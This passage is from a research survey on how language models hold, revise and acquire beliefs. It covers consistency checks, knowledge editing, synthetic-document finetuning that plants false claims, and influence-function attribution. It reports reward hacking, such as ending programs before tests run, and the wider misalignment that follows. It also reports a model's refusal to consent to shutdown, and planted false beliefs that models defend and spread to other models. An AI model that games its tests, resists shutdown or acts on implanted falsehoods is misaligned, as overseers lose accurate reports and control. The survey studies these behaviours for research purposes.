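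*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) obtained its links from a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Maieutic prompting, also from 2022, had a model explain its answers recursively, but it did not check whether the model accepted the resulting rules, and it could not represent premises that support a conclusion only in combination. Entailer did check whether the model accepted the rules. REFLEX extended this by repairing inconsistencies jointly across all the answer options.

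In many of these systems, the links are judged by a different model from the one whose beliefs are in question. *Theorem-of-Thought* (2025) uses a separate inference model to score the links between reasoning steps, then passes confidence along them and selects the graph that best balances high confidence with low uncertainty. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), GPT-4o draws the dependencies between claims in GPT-4's answers to math problems. GPT-4o occasionally drew circular graphs, which the researchers replaced with a simple chain. Links obtained this way may be logically correct, but they don't show that the answering model would accept them.

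Kassner and colleagues suggested keeping one graph across many questions. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a similar approach for questions about a single case file. After each answer, the model restates its commitments in formal logic, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a set of commitments that conflict, which guides the repair.

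*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reexamines a method for playing Twenty Questions that asks a model only how likely a "yes" would be if a given guess were correct, and calculates all the beliefs outside the model. It argues that this restriction is unnecessary for current reasoning models because they can update their beliefs effectively by themselves, in some cases by running code. But developers who drop the outside calculation lose a record guaranteed to match how the system reached its answer.

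### How consistent stated beliefs are now

Entailer is much weaker than current models, and some simple contradictions have become rare. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly one. It still made some errors with combinations of events, such as rating "A and B" as more likely than one of the two alone.

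Other models do worse, and the result depends on how researchers read the answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs, and the sum of its probabilities for the two statements differed from one by an average of 0.293. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average difference was 0.122, and it accepted both statements more often than it rejected both.

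Some of the contradictions that REFLEX repairs may come from how it questions the model. When Kassner and colleagues removed the rules linking statements to their negations, consistency on their development questions fell from 96.1 to 90.4 percent, a larger drop than removing any other type of rule caused.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by treating a model's forecasts as betting odds. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two separate ranges of stock returns, but 0.8167 to the combined range, although the parts add up to 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a bet on each part and sold a third of a bet on the whole would gain about 0.011 whatever happened. To make the forecasts consistent, at least one of them must change by at least that amount, and changing all three by that amount is enough. Like the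 penalty for a repair in REFLEX, the guaranteed profit measures how far a set of stated beliefs is from a consistent one.

Across fifteen models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. The inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all fourteen events in one query, so the model could evidently make its answers consistent but did not do so reliably when questioned about one event at a time. REFLEX queries the model about each statement separately, so it may find contradictions that a single combined query would have prevented.

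A model's answers to separate prompts can still be closely related. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), models responded to sixteen prompts about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others. The cases included patients who might need a kidney test and players who might be the werewolf in a party game. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive benefit of using all the other responses.

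This is good evidence that a capable model's stated confidence is a reasonable number to attach to a node, at least in these tasks. It doesn't help with the links, because a number that predicts how the model will vote in the game doesn't show which clues led to it. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability. About half of the variation in their answers on the same case depended on which reasoning text preceded the answer. A graph assembled from separate conversations could therefore combine beliefs that the model never held together in any one conversation.

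### Whether a language model ought to be consistent

Repairing a set of beliefs makes sense only if inconsistency is a fault. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are language models rational?* whether it is a fault in language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational, meaning that no such standard applies to it.

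Their argument against applying the standard starts from what makes something a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In a model trained only to predict text, the function of internal states is to improve predictions. A false representation that does so is not defective, so by this stricter definition it is not a belief. The training text also contradicts itself, and a good predictor should reflect those contradictions, whereas people learn from a world that contains none.

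The case for the standard relies on later training. Hofweber and colleagues argue that when developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a goal. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model with that goal ought to avoid them.

For degrees of belief, they use a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label "entailment" applied and 0.42 that it did not. Suppose those were its degrees of belief about one text. We can measure their inaccuracy by squaring each one's distance from the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false) and adding the squares.

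| Degrees of belief | Inaccuracy if the label applies | Inaccuracy if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 0.345 and 0.655 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The second pair sums to one and is more accurate in either case. Joyce showed that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set is more accurate whichever statements are true. Accuracy is therefore a reason to make a system's probabilities consistent, even before anyone knows which statements are true. But consistency alone guarantees little. As Li and colleagues point out, a system could pass all their tests by giving each of three labels a probability of 1/3 and each negation 2/3, whatever the text.

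The argument also needs a way to assign degrees of belief to a model. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, and divide by the total probability of assent and dissent. If assent has a probability of 0.45, dissent 0.15 and evasive replies the remaining 0.40, the degree of belief is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This definition doesn't force the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation to sum to one, so a model can fail the test. Li and colleagues' first reading is almost the same calculation, and Qwen3.8-27B fails badly by that measure. It fails less badly by its written probabilities, which the definition gives little reason to ignore. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it doesn't cover a model that lies.

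Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the raters believe rather than what is true. Later training also leaves the earlier goal of prediction in place, so when a model contradicts itself, it could be failing to be rational or succeeding at modeling contradictory text. To distinguish these, they propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. In related work, a model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent its training data was. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective in models, but a pure text predictor would presumably behave the same way even if no such norms applied to it.

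REFLEX does not depend on how this dispute is settled. The combined system is meant to give true answers with consistent support, so a contradiction in the final graph is a failure of the system even if the language model inside it is arational. Saying that the solver had corrected an error in the language model's own reasoning would require the stronger claim that the model is not arational.

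## Planting one false belief and seeing what else changes

Questioning a model can show whether its beliefs agree with one another, but not whether one depends on another. Researchers can test for dependence by changing one belief and seeing what else changes. If beliefs form a web, as Quine thought, changing one should change those that depend on it, whereas if the model stores each fact separately, the others should stay the same.

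Both predictions need qualifying. A model could store two facts separately and still combine them to answer a question, so changing one fact would change every answer the model works out from it. And a belief with many supports should hardly move when one of them changes, just as the estimated date of the letter would hardly move if one of a hundred habits were removed from the evidence. An experiment that alters a single belief can therefore detect step-wise dependence fairly easily, but it may detect almost no effect where the support is holistic.

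### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known early method changes one fact directly in the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. After they disrupted the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", restoring the original outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the right city.

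Their editing method, ROME, treats part of one MLP as a lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of network, outlines how it works. The hidden state for the subject supplies a list of numbers **k**, the key, and a matrix of weights W turns the key into another list, the value. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researcher finds a value **v** that makes the model answer "Rome" and adds a correction Δ to the weights so that

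(W + Δ)**k** ≈ **v**.

The correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers, Δ = (**v** − W**k**)**u**ᵀ, where **u**ᵀ**k** = 1. For any other key **k′**, the output changes by (**v** − W**k**) multiplied by **u**ᵀ**k′**. A rewording with a multiplier of 0.9 gets nine tenths of the change, and a prompt with a multiplier near zero gets almost none. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the keys are, regardless of what follows logically from the tower being in Rome.

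This helps to explain why edits fail when the fact is stated in reverse. A sentence that begins with Rome has a different key from one that begins with the tower. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, even though each follows almost immediately from the other.

Edits of short facts usually carry over to paraphrases, but edits of longer claims do so less reliably. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Believe It or Not* why this happens with AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same family. AlphaEdit takes its key from the hidden state at the last token of the subject, which also contains information about all the earlier words. If the sentence is wordy, the method ties the new fact to that wording as well as to the subject.

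An edit can also bring in related concepts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used an attribution graph to examine an edit that moved the tower from Paris to Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. One of the new features is most active on the word "in" just before "Rome", in a passage about rival popes, so it may mainly help to predict the next word. Its appearance is therefore weak evidence that the model has revised any beliefs about who built the tower or why.

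### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test, which *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists. The questions below are illustrative.

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
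| Logical generalization | Does Rome contain the Eiffel Tower? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | Which country is the tower in? | Italy |
| Compositionality II | Which city has Gustave Eiffel's most famous structure? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Where is *La dame de fer*, "the Iron Lady"? | Rome |
| Relation specificity | How tall is the tower? | The same as before |
| Preservation | Who designed the tower, after an edit that adds a designer? | The new designer and the earlier ones |

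The leading editing methods often failed to make these changes consistently. *RIPPLECOT* reports that models did worst on the two compositional tests, and that in a separate benchmark with questions of two, three and four steps, success fell as the number of steps grew. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalization the hardest category. The method that did best on RippleEdits stated the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The models could therefore draw many of the consequences when the prompt contained the premise, so their failures after an edit may be due to the editing method and don't establish that the original beliefs were unconnected.

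Ripples that do occur are also open to interpretation. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relates them to the similarity between the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise its probability fastest. If training moves the weights a small distance η along the gradient **g**₁ of one fact, the log-probability of a second fact changes by approximately η(**g**₁ · **g**₂), so the second fact becomes more probable if the two gradients point in similar directions.

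Two facts might have similar gradients because one supports the other, or only because they share words and a topic. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripple effects stem mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations. A good control is therefore to test each consequence along with its negation, because the two share nearly all their words but the model's confidence in them should move in opposite directions.

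It is also unclear which other beliefs ought to change. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, perhaps somebody moved it from Paris, or perhaps Eiffel built it there, and each story preserves different beliefs about history. One could even keep the belief that the tower is in France and conclude that Rome is in France. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems with defining the task, building benchmarks, and determining whether models have editable beliefs at all. The paper points out that developers want to be able to make any edit, although some edits have many unknown consequences, and that some claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to have definite consequences. It proposes a partly artificial setting in which an ideal Bayesian reasoner supplies the right answers. Outside such a setting,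 a model that fails a ripple test may have revised its beliefs in a different way from the one the testers had in mind.

### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

Since 2025, much of the work on this question has used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on a large body of invented text that takes a false claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description can settle some questions that a bare edit leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth is still the same length under a false law of gravity. A language model then writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents based on the description, and the researchers train the target model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

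They planted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

- **Events after the model's training data ended:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025.
- **Events before that date:** the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
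- **Subtle errors:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious errors:** gravity follows an inverse cube law.

They used three measures of how deeply a model believed a claim. The first was whether the model used the claim in distant inferences. After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompting and SDF both did well on most claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

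The second measure was resistance to challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but SDF models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a test on Qwen3-32B, having the model think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens barely reduced its belief, and at most 10 percent of the reasoning texts changed sides partway through.

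The third measure used probes to compare the model's internal representation of a planted claim with its representation of ordinary truths. A probe trained on unrelated true and false statements usually classified the planted claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, after either prompting or SDF. A stricter test planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell truth from falsehood even among planted claims. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed every false event dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

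Slocum and colleagues note that a model may believe a planted claim even if probes can distinguish it from other claims. Their documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probes may have detected that difference.

SDF was least successful with egregiously false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A justification graph would have to give the law's node a different value depending on the question. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to a false claim predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an *r*² of nearly 0.6.

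### Consequences learned or worked out

The training documents may have stated some of the consequences that the model seems to have inferred from the planted belief in the bakery budget. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on paraphrases of the description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on distant inferences. They conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. Another possible explanation is that varied documents state more of the consequences outright.

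Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, largely avoid this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put a new fact there that no training document had mentioned. The model often acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it did so 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model did so only 9% of the time, and usually said where it had got the fact. The trained model also used new facts when debugging code and giving advice, and made up authorities to support them, although no document could have taught it those particular consequences.

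These beliefs were shallower than those from SDF, especially under pushback. But when the researchers translated the model's middle-layer states into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up no more often for the planted facts than for true ones. In the original model, these terms came up much more often for the same false facts.

A forum study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, includes the control with negations. It planted three falsehoods in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a probe to estimate the probability the models assigned to 20 consequences of each falsehood and to 20 negations of consequences. The table gives the average changes in probability.

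| Model and planted claim | Claim itself | Consequences | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, wrong way to bake cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| 3B, new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 3B, mathematics varies by location | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 8B, wrong way to bake cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 8B, new dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 8B, mathematics varies by location | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

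In a consistent model, the last two columns would be equal and opposite. The mathematics runs come closest. A shared topic can't explain this result, because it would have moved both columns in the same direction. In the 8B model, the claim about cakes became much more probable without affecting the probability of its consequences.

Training on falsehoods also made the models worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, the average probability gap between the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This effect pulls probabilities toward the middle, but in the 8B mathematics run the averages moved away from the middle, to 0.60 for consequences and 0.28 for negations. That run is therefore fairly good evidence of dependence, though it covers only one claim and a small set of statements.

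*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that their answers shifted less on questions less related in meaning to those conversations, although the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

### A new belief beside an old association

A planted belief can pass the tests of depth and still leave older associations in place. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable prevents the wider bad behavior, so Jose and Stastny tried to plant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents.

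The model endorsed the idea when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and defended it when challenged. But after being trained to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In a second experiment, the documents linked hacking with particular ethical views that the model did not already associate with it, and models that learned to hack adopted those views.

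Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF adds new associations more reliably than it overrides old ones. A graph of the model's beliefs would have shown "hacking is acceptable" as well connected, but it would have missed the old association that still governed what the model learned next. The experiment is about how training generalizes, which is not quite the same as how one belief supports another.

### Which beliefs a model gives up first

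Quine's picture is that we are more reluctant to revise core beliefs, such as general scientific facts, than beliefs at the edge of the web. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested whether models show the same pattern. They paired 1,709 general facts with conflicting observations. For example, they paired the fact that young amphibians live in water with someone's report of seeing one on land.

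The models did three tasks. In the first, they chose the best explanation, either that young amphibians don't live in water or that something unusual, such as food on land, had drawn this one out. In the second, they chose whether to revise the general fact or the claim that nothing unusual was going on. In the third, they wrote their own conclusion. The scores are the percentage of answers that kept the general fact, rounded to whole numbers.

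| Model | Explain | Revise | Write a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 | 16 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84 | 23 | 15 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 64 | 43 | 38 |
| Phi-2 | 91 | 62 | 17 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 61 | 81 | 6 |

The first two tasks offer essentially the same choice in different words, since giving up the claim that nothing unusual was going on means accepting the unusual explanation. Yet on at least 64 percent of the items, GPT-4 kept the general fact in the first task and gave it up in the second. Its choices evidently depended more on the wording than on any stable ranking of beliefs. People did better at revising. Three out of five participants kept the general fact more than half the time, though that is a tiny sample.

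The third task is harder to interpret. When given a report of magnetic cardboard and the claim that cardboard is never magnetic, some models concluded that some cardboard is magnetic. That is correct if the report is true. To keep the general fact, the models would have had to doubt the report, and they seemed to tend to accept what they read in a prompt.

Kim and Thorne also trained GPT-2 on direct denials of general facts and of ordinary ones, and the training overturned both about equally easily. But SDF has trouble implanting egregious claims, which suggests that core beliefs are better protected. Besides using models of different ages, the experiments tested them differently. GPT-2 only had to call a statement false, whereas Slocum and colleagues also challenged their models afterwards. Llama could likewise use the inverse cube law in a calculation, and its older physics reappeared only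 when the question invited criticism.

### From spread to derivation

Models don't seem to weigh training documents the way they weigh evidence in a prompt. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen model on documents containing invented stories, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 meters, along with repeated warnings that the stories were false. The average rate of belief in the stories rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent, although models recognized them as false when the same documents were in a prompt. The warnings, which Pollock would call defeaters, were effective only in the prompt. A belief acquired in training therefore need not rest on the reasons in the training text.

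This is one reason why the spread of a planted belief is better evidence of which beliefs depend on which than of how the model reached a particular answer. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that British shops went decimal in 1981, and it then dates the letter to 1981 or later instead of 1971 or later. The date now seems to depend on the belief about shops. But the original model may have dated the letter by its style, and the training may have created the route from the new pence to the date. Finetuning can change weights throughout the network, whereas replacing "Texas" with "California" changed one step and no weights.

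To test the original answer, the researchers would have to suppress the original model's true belief about the changeover while it dates the letter. If the model no longer arrived at 1971, the belief was probably part of the derivation. If it still arrived at 1971, it might still have used the belief, because many details of the letter's style could support the same date.

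## Tracing an answer back to the training documents

Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the documents that made a finished model likely to give a particular answer. This reverses the order of planting a belief, where they start with documents and look for changes in the model.

Tracing an answer back to the training documents can show where a disposition came from, but not which internal states produced the answer on a given occasion. A friend's recommendation may explain why you think well of a restaurant, although you are eating there tonight because it is raining and the place is next door. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They look for the texts that put a response into a model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, and don't try to explain why the fine-tuned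 assistant gave that response instead of another. An attribution graph, by contrast, represents a forward pass and contains no training documents.

### The effect of one more copy

The direct way to test whether a training document affected an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for every document in a large model's training data would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

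Suppose training has found the weights that minimize the average loss over N documents, where the loss on a document measures how badly the model predicts it. Giving one document *z* a little extra weight ε moves this minimum slightly. The answer's log-probability then changes by approximately

−ε ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and the minus sign moves the weights in the direction that makes the document more probable. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions that the other documents hardly constrain. The remaining term converts the movement of the weights into a change in the answer. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding one more copy of the document, and −1/N to removing it.

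For example, a model might have one weight, its guess at the average of 100 numbers, with half the squared error as the loss. If the average is 50, the gradient for the number 70 is 50 − 70 = −20, and H is 1. The formula gives a rise of 20/100 = 0.2 in the guess when a second copy of the 70 is added. Recalculating the average gives a rise of 20/101, or about 0.198.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it with a method called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the error signals that reach its outputs during training. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million and a set of corrections. They also count only the MLP weights, which excludes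 whatever the attention mechanism learned from a document.

The formula also doesn't strictly apply, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many settings of the weights may be equally good. The version for large models therefore estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model to predict the document better, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or its weights. It doesn't estimate what the model would be like if it had never been trained on the document. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit during training.

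### Checks against retraining

Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the effects of such nudges, not with retraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did retrain models, but only on fine-tuning data. In one test, they removed 2,000 of 8,000 reading-comprehension examples and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the rest. Its accuracy was 57 percent when the removed examples were random, 38 percent when they were the ones estimated to be most influential, and 43 percent when they were chosen by the similarity of their gradients, which needs no Hessian. The estimates therefore identify groups of examples that matter, though gradient similarity does nearly as well and takes much less computation.

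Other researchers have had less success. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common benchmark that uses GPT-2 models trained on 100 different halves of a small collection of text. A method does well if its influence scores, summed over the texts in each half, predict which halves give the lower loss. Doing well on this benchmark doesn't show that a method can identify which documents gave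 a large model a particular belief.

### What larger models draw on

Grosse and colleagues studied models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 percent of the sampled passages supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. But individual passages rarely had an influence above 0.1, which would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 1.11. The researchers concluded that the answers came from many passages together.

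The kind of passage that ranked highest changed with the size of the model. For one query, an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, the smallest model's top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with it. The largest model's top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. A scene like this may help to explain why the model can write such a refusal, but it is not a premise that supports refusing. Its influence also doesn't show that anything resembling the scene was active when the model answered. Both a logical and a psychological reconstruction of the answer can therefore leave out an influential document.

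They also found that influence fell to nearly zero when a passage mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. Edits to a model's weights have a similar limitation.

### Facts and procedures in five million documents

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from text both models had trained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The others asked for two-step arithmetic or the solution of a linear equation, depending on the model.

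The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, these contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions, even when the researchers counted steps found in separate documents. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The sample did contain answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

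The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's. One worksheet on the order of operations was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It contained 5 − 3 = 2, a step in one of those questions, but that can't explain its influence on the other 10.

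If documents teach a procedure, a document that helps with one slope question should help with others. The researchers therefore took every pair of questions and correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents for one question with their scores for the other. Each task had 190 pairs of its own questions. The table shows how many of these had a higher correlation than any pair combining a question from that task with a question of another kind.

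| Task | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a line | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slope of a line | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

Factual questions almost never passed the equivalent test. The comparison included control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For linear equations, Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation. Layout also affects the correlation in the other tasks. Two slope questions with the same answer, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because the model had used fewer line breaks in one solution.

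The scores cover the whole written solution, including phrases such as "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", and the numbers seem to have contributed little to the correlations. The shared documents may therefore have taught the model more about how to lay out such a solution than about how to subtract 4 from 7. Calculating influence on the digits alone would help to separate these two effects.

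### Two measures of spread

Ruis and colleagues proposed that a model with a general strategy should draw on many documents, each contributing a little to many questions. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the amount of information in the answer. On this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, and the total influence of the documents varied less from one reasoning question to another.

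Each document had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers in absolute terms, but the influence on reasoning was slightly more concentrated in the top documents. Among the top 500 documents, influence fell with rank as a power law. For questions the larger model got right, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. At those rates, the 500th document has about 11 percent as much influence as the first for a reasoning question and 14 percent for a factual one.

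The difference is small and may be noise. For the reasoning question with the steepest decline, the top document was about lunar eclipses. Still, the researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in the training text for a model to memorize it. If so, a single remembered fact could depend on more of that text than a method of calculation does.

Their sample was also a small part of the training text, so it may have missed rare documents that the models relied on for reasoning. The researchers think this unlikely, because the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant and the sums were very simple. More troubling, the two models' rankings were almost unrelated, although the models had trained on the same data. The average correlation across 36 questions that both models answered was 0.02. Even for a question about the capital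 of Belgium, which both answered identically, the correlation was only 0.19. Models of different sizes may learn the same fact from different texts, as the shutdown example suggests, but unreliable scores would also produce low correlations.

Repetition makes low scores harder to interpret. Suppose 50 documents say that Brussels is the capital of Belgium, and any 20 of them would be enough for the model to learn it. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence near zero. The belief would seem to rest on a web of small considerations, although it rests on one claim repeated 50 times. Berker would call this v-support between sufficiently large groups of documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents make attribution less accurate.

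### Training without the relevant sentences

A stricter test is to remove the evidence before training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences relevant to a set of facts or a grammatical pattern. For the facts, they removed every sentence that named both of the things a fact connects, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one of them if that one was fairly rare.

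Removing these sentences had surprisingly little effect, lowering accuracy from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on 3,221 facts with reasonable support in Wikipedia. The full model answered about 660 of them correctly. The model trained on the filtered text missed only 261 of those, so it got about 400 right without any sentence the filter could recognize as stating them. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since the models chose from lists of candidates and could favor common answers. The filter also missed some ways of naming people and places. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model learned a fact from the sentences that state it.

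For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers tested whether influence functions could find those sentences in the full collection. They ranked each sentence by how much more it supported the right answer than a wrong one. In the Wikipedia model, at best 26 percent of the top ten sentences named both parties, compared with 35 percent in a model trained on other text. Many of the rest named only one. The method did better on some grammatical patterns, with up to 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", but reached only 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". Many of its apparent mistakes were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

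These models are far smaller than Cohere's, and the researchers trained each one only once. Even so, the results weaken any conclusion drawn from an answer's absence among the top documents, because the method often misses sentences that mattered. They weaken the contrast between facts and reasoning less, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

### A skill with many sources can still run in steps

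Experiments that change the training data independently support the claim about procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before giving them ordinary language, code or mathematics, and the early training improved what they learned later. Ruis and colleagues left out fine-tuning, but *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) studied it using influence functions and found that difficult math examples and easy code examples helped with reasoning in both subjects.

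Models still need to learn individual facts as well as procedures. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) divided a fixed training budget between single facts and worked chains of reasoning. When the chains were longer, it was better to give single facts a larger share of the budget, because each chain took up so much of the budget and many facts never appeared in any chain.

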